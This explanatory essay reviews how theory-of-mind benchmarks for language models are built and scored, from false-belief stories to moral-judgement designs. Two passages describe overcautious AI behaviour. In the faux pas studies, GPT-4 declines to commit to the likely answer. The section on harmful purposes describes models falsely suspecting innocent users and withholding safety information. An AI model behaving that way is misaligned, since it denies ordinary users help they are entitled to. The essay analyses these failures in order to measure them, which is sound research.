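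Other researchers wrote questions about more deeply nested beliefs. In HI-TOM, by He, Wu and colleagues (2023), five characters move objects and then talk to each other, sometimes deceptively. Each story comes with five questions, which range from where the object really is to a fourth-order belief about its location. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) lists 15 answer options per question, so random guessing would be correct about 6.7% of the time.

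Stories that include deception need a rule for who trusts whom. In HI-TOM (He et al.), listeners believe a speaker who left the room after they did, since that person may know more. In one story, Aiden leaves the workshop, and Isabella then moves a pear before leaving herself. Later, Aiden announces that the pear is in a blue drawer. The three characters who left before Aiden believe him, but Isabella doesn't. HI-TOM states its assumptions with every story, which is fair to the model, but the test then partly measures whether the model can follow a rule that people don't usually use to decide whom to trust.

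In June 2023, GPT-4 answered 58% of the HI-TOM questions correctly, or 60% when it wrote a chain of thought. He and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counted an answer as correct only if the model had correctly answered all the lower-order questions about the same story. By this standard, models' scores fell from nearly perfect on questions about the real location to nearly zero on fourth-order beliefs. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), however, reports that GPT-4 matched adults on second- to sixth-order questions. That study used true-or-false questions about different stories. Both results are now historical, but they show that "GPT-4 can handle fourth-order beliefs" means little unless we know which test was used.

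Sclar, Yu and colleagues used a program, ExploreToM, to search for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It builds a story three events at a time. After each addition it asks the model questions about the story so far, then continues with the versions that produced the most mistakes and seem likely to meet the researchers' requirements, such as having three characters. Route planners use the same search method, A*, to find a short path without trying every road.

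GPT-4o's score fell to 9% on one group of these stories, in which characters moved objects between containers and rooms. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 0% on a group that included characters who were distracted or secretly watching. These results date from December 2024. The questions seem to have been clear enough, since human answers matched the program's on 99 of the 100 that the researchers checked.

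The search had picked these stories because the models failed on them, so we can't infer from the 9% how often GPT-4o would be wrong about an ordinary story. GPT-4o got 61% right even on a random sample of belief questions from all the stories designed to make it fail, and 68% right on stories designed to make Llama fail.

Models also made mistakes on ExploreToM questions that didn't require reasoning about other people's minds. About half of the questions had the same answer whichever character they asked about, so a model could answer them just by following the facts. GPT-4o got only 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions where the characters' beliefs differed. Before reporting a low ExploreToM score as a failure of theory of mind, researchers should check whether the model knew where the object was.

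ExploreToM requires a programmer to write the belief updates for each new type of action by hand, and its characters often do things for no particular reason. When a language model turned the list of events into a more natural story, human agreement with the answer key dropped to 89%.

Sclar, Yu and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the stories, which raised its score on ToMi from 68% to 95%. On FANToM, a benchmark made of conversations, the share of question sets it got completely right stayed close to zero (0.3% before training and 0.2% after). A model can therefore become very good at ToMi without getting better at following who knows what in a conversation. The researchers suggest that the FANToM conversations were too long for a model trained on short texts.

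Cheap models' more recent scores on these benchmarks are surprisingly modest. In October 2026, Chung and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6-Luna scored 71% on a subset of ToMi, 85% on BigToM and 65% on HI-TOM. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better on the first two, with 72% and 87%. The models had to return only the label of an option, so they might have scored higher with a chain of thought. Ambiguous questions like the one about the pantry may also keep good models from scoring much higher on ToMi.

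### FANToM: conversations with people missing

A narrator can easily give the answer away, for instance by mentioning that Carlos didn't see someone move the apple. People rarely say such things in conversation, so *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 256 conversations in which people leave and come back. A language model wrote the conversations, which are small talk about topics such as pets and retirement. Characters leave to fetch coffee or deal with an expiring parking meter.

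In one conversation, Kailey steps out, and Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey comes back, but nobody repeats the breed. The model being tested reads everything, including the part that Kailey missed, and then has to keep its own information separate from hers. Kim and colleagues ask about this in six ways:

| Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Free response |
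| The same question | Choice of two answers |
| Who knows the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" | List of names |
| Does David know the correct answer to it? | Yes or no, for each character |
| Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | List of names |
| Does Sally know this? | Yes or no, for each character |

The third and fourth questions require the model to identify the breed before working out who knows it, while the last two state the breed. All six depend on who was there when Linda mentioned the breed, so a model that has understood the conversation should get them all right. Kim and colleagues call it "illusory theory of mind" when a model answers some of them correctly and fails on others.

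Their main measure is the share of question sets in which the model gets every answer right. One version covers all six types of question, while the version they use to compare models with people leaves out the free responses. In June 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3% on this second version, or 26.6% with a chain of thought. When the researchers retested the same named version of GPT-4 in October, it scored 4.1%, or 14.8% with a chain of thought.

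In June, GPT-4 chose the right belief from two options 73% of the time, but only 38% of its lists of who could answer the question and 36% of its lists of who knew the fact were right. Models more often listed people who didn't know the information than left out people who did. With chain of thought, models wrongly included people less often, but most models wrongly left people out more often.

Training on similar conversations didn't remove the inconsistency. Kim and colleagues trained a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, on part of the benchmark and tested it on new topics. It chose the right belief 93% of the time, about as often as people did, but answered every question in a set correctly only 54% of the time.

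### What an all-or-nothing score adds up to

Some of the drop from individual questions to whole sets is simply arithmetic. Suppose a set has five questions, and a model answers each correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one question makes a mistake on another no more or less likely, the chance of getting all five right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

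A model that answers 90% of questions correctly therefore scores 59% if its errors are independent. It would score 90% if it got every question wrong in some sets and none wrong in the others, but only 50% if no set had more than one error. With ten questions per set and independent errors, it would score 35%. This matters for FANToM, which has a separate yes-or-no question for each character.

This makes the all-or-nothing score hard to compare with ordinary percentages, but it can show whether errors cluster. The 11 graduate students who provided FANToM's human baseline answered 32 sets of questions between them. They got 30 of the belief questions right, and 29 of each kind of list question. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 77% of the sets to be entirely correct, but 28 of the 32 (87.5%) were. The students' eight mistakes all fell in the same four sets, which suggests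 that a student who lost track of a conversation got several questions about it wrong.

GPT-4's errors also clustered a little. Its June scores for belief choices, questions about who could answer and questions about who knew would give an all-or-nothing score of about 6% if they were independent, but it scored 12.3%. That score was low mostly because GPT-4 did badly on the lists, so a tester who reports an all-or-nothing score should also give the results for each type of question.

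A strict score is still useful. Someone who tells a colleague about Kailey's dog question needs to know both that Kailey missed the answer and that David heard it, and a program that helps a team share information will cause problems if it gets either wrong. Strict scoring also makes lucky guesses matter much less, because someone tossing a coin would get all four yes-or-no questions right only one time in 16.

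### The 2026 rerun

In a 2026 rerun of FANToM on 174 question sets, GPT-5.5 had an all-or-nothing score of 67.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. These scores are far above GPT-4's 12.3% in 2023 but still below the students' 87.5%. If errors were independent and each set had five questions, GPT-5.5 would be right on about 92% of individual questions and the students on about 97%.

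The newer models did well when choosing between two beliefs but worse when listing everyone who knew something. One of two recurring mistakes was to assume that latecomers knew what had been said before they joined. In one conversation, Nathaniel joins after Josue has talked about volunteering in an Ecuadorian village, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated the story as something the whole group knew, including Nathaniel.

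The other mistake was to demand explicit confirmation. Cash is present when Tatianna explains how she has used her own difficulties to help other people, and he hears Jada praise her for turning a challenge into an opportunity. GPT-5.5 was too cautious about what Cash could be expected to know, because nobody had spelled it out. Mistakes like this leave people off lists they belong on, whereas the more common problem in 2023 was including people wrongly.

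Some answer keys are open to dispute. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and says she's back. Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is what Collin believes about Nina's knowledge of the tradition. The keyed answer is that he believes she doesn't know it, since Nina wasn't there when he explained it. A model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

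The model's answer is at least as good as the official one. The mix-up may come from how Kim and colleagues generated the conversations. Their instructions to the language model described any character who joined as coming back, which could lead it to have a newcomer say so. The researchers had crowdworkers check the conversations and the two-option answers, and removed the 8.6% of question sets they marked as wrong, but some problems evidently remained. A tester who asked for the tested model's reasoning could tell whether it had lost track of who was in the room or had understood the scene differently.

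Two changes limit comparison with the 2023 scores. The rerun used a fifth of the benchmark's 870 sets, though the sample kept roughly the original mix of short and long conversations and of easier and harder beliefs. It also replaced the original computer rules for grading answers with another language model, GPT-5.4-nano. The rules may have rejected some correct answers for their wording, so GPT-4 might have scored a little higher with the new grader. The change of grader probably explains little of the 55-point rise, since the original all-or-nothing score relied on names, choices and yes-or-no answers, which are fairly easy to check.

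The human score is uncertain because it comes from only 32 sets, and a reasonable range for it is about 72% to 95%. The students also didn't have to answer the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for anyone who had already made the lists. The models did have to answer them, so they had more chances to make a mistake. GPT-5.5 is probably still behind people on this test, but the gap may well be smaller than 20 points.

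### Choosing an answer or writing one

Multiple choice is easy to grade, but the options give the model information. If a tester asks whether Lena will look in the chest or the locker, the model no longer has to consider the wardrobe. Well-chosen wrong options can offset some of this. In FANToM, the wrong option is that Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever, which repeats words from the conversation. The right option, that Kailey doesn't know the breed, shares fewer words with it. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, chose correctly only 38% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model seems to have been drawn to the wrong option.

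Free-response questions are closer to how people use language models, and they were often harder. GPT-4 in June 2023 scored 73% with answer options and 65% without them, and Llama 2 scored 38% and 18%. But these scores also depend on the grader. Kim and colleagues used a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and counted a response as correct if its numbers were closer to those of the right answer than to those of the wrong one. They found that nonsense, such as a character's name repeated several times, could be closer to the right answer, so they also measured how many words each response shared with the right answer.

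Some benchmarks compromise between the two formats. ExploreToM asks for the name of a room or container, or for a yes or no, so the model has to produce the answer but a simple program can check it. *ToMChallenges* (2023) puts the same question in several formats, including multiple choice, true or false and an open question. A model that knows where Neila thinks Juanita will look for a towel should be able to answer correctly in all of them.

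*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) has the model read a story and write down the relevant facts and everything each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but also write that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob missed the move, so he has no reason to think that. Asking only where Bob will look wouldn't reveal the mistake.

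OmniToM covers 895 stories, and its answer key lists 22,343 facts and beliefs, about 25 per story. In a second task, the model receives these statements and labels them, for instance as true or false, or as private or shared. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the first task, scoring 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the second, with 86% of its labels correct. The models were better at recording facts than at working out which character knew them.

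Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but still said that an absent character knew what had happened. Models also ranked differently on the two tests. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, came second at writing out the beliefs but last of nine on the ordinary questions. Either the tests measure different abilities, or at least one of them partly measures something else, such as how well a model follows layout instructions.

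Grading 25 free-form statements per story is difficult, and so is writing the answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the key, after scoring 73 on the same task against keys that people had written for 21 other stories. A model could therefore lose points for disagreeing with Claude where Claude was wrong. When Bawatneh and colleagues used a key written by Mistral Large instead, scores rose by 2 to 7 points. The choice of grader mattered more. GPT-5 graded the published results and agreed with human graders 88% of the time. Replacing it with Llama 3.3 70B, which agreed 76% of the time, raised scores by 14 to 19 points but hardly changed the order of the models.

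## Writing questions about intentions and motives

We can predict where Lena will look for the violin from the record of who saw what, but we can't work out why Tom moved it. He may have been stealing it, hiding it as a joke, or getting it away from a leaking ceiling. His text to Mira makes theft unlikely, since thieves don't usually tell the owner where to look, but it fits both the joke and the leak. To make one answer better than the others, the writer has to add a cue, such as water dripping onto the chest.

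The cue has to favour one answer without stating it. "Tom was worried about the leak, so he moved the violin" leaves nothing to infer. Questions about motives are harder to write because the same action can fit several motives. Tom may have protected the violin out of kindness to Mira or because he would have to pay for any damage.

What a character knows can also rule out an intention. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot named Tinklo, who lives on a space station without plants and knows nothing about them. Tinklo sways from side to side and sometimes bends to the ground, and the question asks what it might be imitating. A robot bending to pick something up is a better answer than a sunflower in the wind or a person smelling a rose, because Tinklo can't imitate a flower it has never heard of. A careless reader will choose one of the flower answers. People got 93%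 of such questions right. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 got 27% right in English, about the same as guessing among four options, and the June version got 3%.

Sarıtaş and colleagues distinguish the intentions behind actions from communicative intentions, which concern what a speaker wants a listener to understand or do. The two need different kinds of test question.

### When people mean more than they say

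A passenger who remarks that the petrol station ahead looks cheap may be hinting that the driver should stop. Someone who steps into a downpour and says "Lovely weather" is being ironic. A wedding guest who thinks the marriage won't last but tells the bride she'll be very happy is telling a white lie, a falsehood meant to spare someone's feelings. A faux pas is a remark that hurts or embarrasses someone because the speaker doesn't know, or has forgotten, an important fact.

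For *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested 250 people, about 50 per test, and three language models. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, tested in April 2023, and LLaMA2-70B, tested that autumn. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. In one of the tests, strange stories, the person or model has to explain why a character says or does something that isn't literally true, such as a lie or a bluff.

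| Test | GPT-4 compared with people | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse | Better |

All three models, like the people, were nearly perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. Most of the tests were already published, so the researchers wrote new stories for those tests. GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories as on the originals, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers, although the new stories followed the same logic.

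The faux pas results were odd. GPT-4 did well on everything else and badly here, while the weakest model got almost everything right.

### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

In one story, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round and says, "Oh, those curtains are horrible, I hope you're going to get some new ones." The scored question was whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The answer marked correct was no, because a friend who knew would hardly have said that.

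Both GPT models identified that Jill would be hurt, but they usually answered that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. Only 2 of 349 responses claimed that she did.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might have been unable to work out what Lisa knew, they might have thought of several possibilities without ranking them, or they might have judged ignorance most likely but declined to commit to it. The researchers therefore asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 gave the keyed answer every time.

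This doesn't quite settle the matter, because every story contained a faux pas. A model that assumed everyone was ignorant would also have got a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one, Michael, who was an awkward, poetry-writing schoolboy, meets a former classmate named Amanda at a reunion. She says one of three things:

- She hopes an awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't there tonight, which suggests that she hasn't recognised Michael.
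- She asks where the bar is, which gives no clue.
- She asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she remembers him.

GPT-4's answers, like people's, changed in the right direction for both informative endings. LLaMA2-70B chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the question about the bar, but its answers to the other two endings didn't reliably differ. Its excellent score on the original test was therefore probably due in large part to a general tendency to choose "didn't know".

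The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could make the inference but tended not to commit to it. Even when the question was about likelihood, it sometimes didn't commit. For endings like the one about poetry, 17 of GPT-4's 90 answers expressed uncertainty, compared with none of the 298 human answers. Strachan and colleagues suggest that training GPT-4 not to make unsupported claims may have made its answers cautious. This is plausible, but they couldn't examine its training to check.

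"It's unclear" is also, strictly speaking, a defensible answer about Lisa, since she could have known and been rude. To test whether a model can infer what someone probably knew, a tester should ask what is most likely. The original wording also measures how much evidence a model needs before it gives a definite answer, which may matter more to someone who needs one.

In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 on another version of the faux pas stories in November 2023. They told it to give the single most likely answer and put itself in the characters' shoes. It scored 92%, compared with 95% for adults in an earlier study. The instructions may have helped, but the researchers also asked more questions about each story and didn't mark an answer wrong for being tentative. GPT-4 still used words such as "maybe" in about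 36% of its answers in English and 42% in German.

### Recognising a motive and supplying one

The hints in ToMBench come from everyday situations, many suggested by social media posts. Its 2,860 multiple-choice questions also cover irony, several kinds of lie and faux pas. On the Chinese-language questions about intentions, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 78%, compared with 90% for graduate students. Across all eight tasks, GPT-4's best average was 75%, compared with 85% for the students.

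Multiple choice makes questions about motives particularly easy. A reader who hasn't thought of a reason for the wedding guest's remark may recognise "to avoid upsetting the bride" when it appears in a list. Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect for white lies in *TactfulToM*.

Liu and colleagues start each story with a lie, the truth and the real reason for the lie. In one case, a character falsely says she has a reservation tonight because she wants to turn down an invitation without hurting anyone's feelings. The conversation may reveal that she has no reservation, reveal only that she hasn't decided what to do tonight, or leave the truth out. Characters join and leave the conversation, so an accomplice may know everything while the target hears only the lie. The benchmark has 100 such conversations and about 6,700 questions.

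In one test, researchers ask whether a character's statement is true and why the character made it. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. People scored above 85% on every type of question they answered, and the models did substantially worse overall. Even the best model answered both questions about a lie correctly less than half the time.

When four models had to explain the lie in their own words, after writing a chain of thought, their scores fell sharply:

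| Model | Motive chosen from options | Motive in its own words, by grading method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 26% to 36% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 17% to 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57% | 10% to 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% | 11% to 24% |

The options clearly helped, but these figures probably exaggerate how much. Liu and colleagues graded each free answer by matching it to the most similar option, using either an automatic comparison of words and meanings or DeepSeek-V3. This could have matched a sensible motive in unexpected words to a wrong option. People answered the motive question only in its multiple-choice form, so we don't know how many would have given the reason marked correct without seeing the options.

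DeepSeek-V3 also had more trouble recognising a lie when nothing else in the conversation contradicted it. It got 35% of these questions right, compared with 79% when another remark contradicted the lie. Without a contradiction, the reader has to notice that the speaker has a reason to lie. Some caution is reasonable here too, since someone who wants to avoid a party may also have a genuine reservation.

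By late 2025, many of the older tasks had become easy for language models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in 46 tasks, some familiar from earlier benchmarks and some new. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max averaged over 80%. Most models did well on non-literal speech, and average accuracy on questions from the older tasks mostly fell between 90% and 100%. The new tasks were harder, but some tested what a person can see or hear, which has little to do with motives.

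Newer scores don't show steady progress. In October 2026, Chung and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6-Luna scored 74% on a selection of ToMBench questions and 82% on a selection from CogToM, while the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75% and 78%. In the original ToMBench study, that version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged about 59% in English across all abilities. The gap suggests that the ToMBench selection was easier, or that the two studies asked or scored the questions differently, so it's risky to compare a model's score on part of a benchmark with an older score on the whole.

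### Working back from an action to a goal

When nobody speaks, a reader has to infer a goal from what someone does. Researchers often formalise this as Bayesian inverse planning, which uses Bayes' rule to run planning in reverse, from the action back to the goal. For a single action, the formula is

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(action).

P(goal) is how likely the goal is before we see the action, and P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to act this way. P(action) is the overall chance of the action, which is the sum of P(action | goal) × P(goal) over all possible goals.

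Suppose Omar comes into the kitchen wanting either cake or toast, and we think the two are equally likely. If he wants cake, the probability that he opens the fridge is 0.8. If he wants toast, it's 0.3, since he may need butter. When he opens the fridge, the probability that he wants cake becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 = 0.73.

A second action with the same probabilities would raise the probability that Omar wants cake to 0.88. But the calculation assumes that he thinks the cake is in the fridge. If he thinks it's on the counter, the chance that he opens the fridge when he wants cake might be only 0.1. Opening the fridge would then lower the probability that he wants cake from 0.5 to 0.25. As Bennett warned, the same action can be evidence for or against a goal, depending on what the person believes.

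A fuller model therefore includes both goals and beliefs. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities for where each object is. These probabilities change as the person looks around. The method compares every combination of goal and belief by how well it predicts the whole series of actions.

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for questions about a person moving around a home. The model being tested receives a video, a text description or both, and has to work out what the person is looking for or believes. Jin and colleagues found that the language models of the time, including those that accept images or video, weren't reliable at this. They got better results with BIP-ALM, a system that combines the video and text into a single record of events. A language model then estimates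 how likely each action would be for a given goal and belief, and the inverse-planning formula uses these estimates to infer the person's goal and belief. Because the results come from the combined system, they don't show that the language model could have done the task alone.

Designers of these systems originally had to specify which mental states mattered for each kind of question. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), a later method chooses them automatically, and another uses a planner's probabilities to train a model to answer directly.

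*MuMA-ToM* (2024) adds a second person, who may be helping or hindering the first. Suppose Kevin is looking for something, and Jessica tells him she saw it on the coffee table in the living room. If it's in the bedroom cabinet, she may be mistaken or may be misleading him. One question therefore includes the assumption that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, so the best answer is that she's trying to hinder Kevin. Other questions state the person's goal and ask about their belief. Stating either the belief or the goal makes the other much easier to infer and the answer key easier to defend.

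*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrated stories based on a psychological test for children. The model receives each story in parts and answers questions in its own words along the way. It gets credit for a story only if all its answers are right. Of 21 stories about intentions that can be answered from the text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 got 19 completely right without seeing the pictures and GPT-5.4 got 16. People who answered a sample of these stories got 67% right.

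Other stories require the pictures. Of the 41 such stories about intentions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 11 (27%) completely right and GPT-5.4 got 10 (24%), while people got 40% of their sample right. We can't attribute the whole drop to the pictures, because these stories also involve different tasks, but the mistakes suggest that working out what another person can see was part of the difficulty.

In a story from the original children's test, Marie asks her father for "the big cookie" for school. There are three cookies, but from where he stands he can see only the small and medium ones, so he packs the medium one, thinking it's the one she wants. Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted that he would pack the largest. When told that he had packed the medium one, they explained that the largest might be too big for a snack. That is an ordinary motive for a parent, but it implies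 that he overruled Marie when he was trying to do what she asked.

In a game, the tester can score a player's results without deciding what an opponent meant. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had people and models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect (*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, 2026). The employer was a program that adapted to the player's choices. In tests between August and October 2025, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round, and 27.8 when the researchers made it predict the employer's choice first.

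Even here, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better inference. Making Gemini 2.0 Flash predict first raised its earnings from 14.2 to 22.4 points, but its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, so the extra points can't have come from understanding the employer well.

### A harmful purpose behind an ordinary request

An assistant also has to infer a goal from an action when someone asks which medicines are dangerous together. If a worried parent and a would-be poisoner are equally likely to ask in those words, the question doesn't change the probability of either purpose. The model needs another cue, such as an earlier message expressing hatred for a relative. People can disguise their purpose by leaving out such cues or giving a respectable reason for asking.

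A model can miss a user's harmful purpose and help them hurt someone. It can also wrongly suspect an innocent user, for example by insulting a worried parent and perhaps withholding information that would have kept their child safe. A tester has to measure both mistakes, because a model can avoid the first by suspecting everyone and the second by suspecting no one.

The second mistake, flagging innocent people, is easy to overlook because harmful purposes are rare. Suppose 10,000 people ask about medicines, and 10 of them mean harm. A model flags 9 of those 10, but also 5% of the others, which is about 500 innocent people. Fewer than 2% of the people it flags mean any harm. A test made up only of harmful requests would give this model a score of 90% without measuring how often it flags innocent people.

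The faux pas experiment shows how different the two error rates can look. Besides asking what the speaker knew, Strachan and colleagues asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have. These were the shares of "yes" answers for the three kinds of ending:

| | Speaker seems not to know | No clue | Speaker seems to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
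| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the first kind of ending was meant to contain an offensive remark. All three models would have scored perfectly on a test containing only faux pas, even though LLaMA2-70B also judged a question about where the bar was to be offensive. GPT-4 was about as restrained as people in judging remarks offensive. These results are from 2023 and concern tactless remarks, and a model could be good at noticing those and still misjudge a dangerous request.

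Some established tests don't penalize false suspicion. The Social Stories Questionnaire, which Holl-Etten and colleagues also used, has 20 passages with an upsetting remark and 10 without. Readers earn a point for each upsetting remark they identify but lose nothing for reporting one in the other 10 passages.

CogToM includes a new task called Harmful Intention, and models did noticeably worse on it than on other questions about intentions. But the task asks about characters in short scenes, and the reported accuracy doesn't separate missed harm from false suspicion. A better test for an assistant would pair the same request with two conversations, one that points to harm and one that doesn't, and score the pairs as BigToM does for true and false beliefs. The tester should still report the two kinds of mistake separately, because two models with the same score may make opposite mistakes.

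### Checking the questions

Before using a question about a motive, the writer should check whether more than one answer fits. In a ToMBench example, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him, but Mike feels guilty. He might feel guilty because his brother works all the time to pay for his lessons, or because he made a serious mistake in the competition and is afraid someone will find out. Both explanations are plausible, so a model that picks the one scored as wrong may still understand guilt. Before writing the options, the writer can look for other plausible answers by asking people to explain Mike's guilt in their own words.

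Several people should then answer the question independently. ToMBench had its question writers answer each other's questions, discuss disagreements and revise the items, after which they agreed on 99.4% of the answers. Graduate students who hadn't taken part in those discussions matched the answer key only 85% of the time. For stories about persuasion, the writers agreed on 95% of the answers and the students matched 70%. Carelessness may explain some of the difference, but agreement after a discussion can make a question look clearer than it is.

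Tong and colleagues had two trained students answer each CogToM question without seeing the other's answer, then compared the students' rate of agreement to the models' accuracy. If people disagree about a task and models do badly on it, the questions may be unclear. But on some tasks the students agreed more than 90% of the time while the models' average accuracy was between 30% and 80%, so unclear questions are a less convincing explanation for the models' errors there. GPT-5.1 had helped write most of the questions, and the researchers revised or discarded some where its answer differed from a person's. This may have removed questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong.

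The question must also be impossible to answer reliably without the cue. Liu and colleagues found that models did especially well on white lies about things like Santa Claus, which they could recognise as false without following who knew what in the conversation. Pictures can also reveal the answer. About 567 of the 844 images generated for CoMMET needed correction. In one, a mother apologises for not buying the right toy while the toy lies in plain view of her child.

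The simplest check is to remove the cue. If the ceiling no longer leaks in the story and the model still answers that Tom moved the violin to protect it, the model didn't need the leak to give that answer. It may simply attribute good intentions by default.

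## Writing moral questions that turn on what someone knew or meant

Suppose Tom moves Mira's violin because the ceiling is leaking, then trips and cracks it. Mira will probably blame him less than if he had thrown it at a wall and it had landed unharmed on a sofa. People partly excuse accidents, and they condemn failed attempts to cause harm. A moral verdict can therefore show whether a model considers what a person knew or meant, as long as the model couldn't reach the same verdict from what happened alone.

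### Crossing belief with outcome

In a story that Liane Young and colleagues used in 2007, Grace and a friend visit a chemical plant. The friend asks for sugar in her coffee, and Grace stirs in white powder from a container beside the machine. The label says either "sugar" or "toxic", and Grace believes it. The powder may be sugar or poison whatever the label says, so the two beliefs and two outcomes give four versions of the story. Fiery Cushman used a similar design in 2008. According to *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, three later studies used it to examine whether a brain region involved in theory of mind also affects moral judgment.

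The table shows invented ratings on a blame scale from 1 to 7. The last column is for a model whose ratings depend only on whether the friend dies.

| Version | Grace's belief | The powder | People | Model that reads only outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm meant or done | Sugar | Sugar | 1 | 1 |
| Accident | Sugar | Poison | 3 | 6.5 |
| Failed attempt | Poison | Sugar | 5 | 1 |
| Intended harm | Poison | Poison | 6.5 | 6.5 |

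We measure the effect of belief on people's ratings by comparing versions with the same outcome. When Grace believes the powder is poison, people give her 4 more points of blame if her friend is fine and 3.5 more if the friend dies, an average of 3.75. The friend's death adds 2 points when Grace meant well and 1.5 when she didn't, an average of 1.75. Belief therefore affects people's ratings about twice as much as outcome does in this example. The model's ratings show no effect of belief and a 5.5-point effect of outcome.

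People also consider both whether someone caused harm and whether they meant to. *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties* describes a theory in which separate mental processes assess the two. *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* reports Cushman's finding that the punishment people think someone deserves depends on both.

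The model in the table agrees perfectly with people in the two versions where Grace's belief is true, so only the accident and the failed attempt show that it judges differently. Both of these mention sugar and poison, so a model that takes the cruder shortcut of reacting to alarming words can't tell them apart. The tester should also ask what Grace thought was in the container, or whether it was reasonable of her to use it, as the SimpleToM benchmark does with other stories. If the model misunderstood her belief, a bad verdict doesn't show that it ignores beliefs when judging people.

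Older collections of moral questions seldom had this structure. ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, was an influential early example. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks that mainly check whether a model's answers match predefined labels, human preferences or judgments about safety. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers usually built such collections by asking one group of people to write stories, with few restrictions, and another group to label them. This produces many examples cheaply, but the writers don't control what differs between one story and the next.

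Someone who has to invent a wrong act will probably describe a person who means harm and causes it. Suppose intention and outcome match in 90 of 100 stories, and the other 10 are accidents and failed attempts. A model that judges only by outcome will get 90% right. To show that the model is sensitive to intention, the tester needs pairs of stories that have the same act and outcome and differ only in the person's mental state.

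When changing the motive in a story, it's easy to change something else by mistake. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) tested models on stories about deception. In one version, a doctor who doesn't feel like comforting an upset patient wants a dying woman to believe that her dead son is well. In another, he wants her to believe it so that she can die peacefully. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 always judged the first deception forbidden and the second permissible, as most people did. But the first story also says that the woman would want to know the truth, and the second says that she will die within the hour, so GPT-4 could have based its verdicts on either of those facts instead of the motive.

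### Accidents that someone should have prevented

Grace has a good excuse because the label misled her. Rosa's excuse for using the wrong jar is weaker, since she knew about Karim's allergy and could have smelled the contents. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates such cases using a theory by Malle and colleagues. According to the theory, when someone causes harm without meaning to, people ask whether that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Rosa arguably had both. If a heavy cold had blocked her nose, she would have had the same duty but less ability to notice the peanut butter. Two accidents can deserve quite different amounts of blame, so a writer who wants to compare an accident with a failed attempt has to decide how careful the person who caused the accident was.

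Luck complicates this further. In an example from Almeida and colleagues, John and Paul drive home equally drunk, but only John hits a pedestrian. People often judge John more harshly, although both men took the same risk. Philosophers call this moral luck. Some of the difference may come from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once it has happened.

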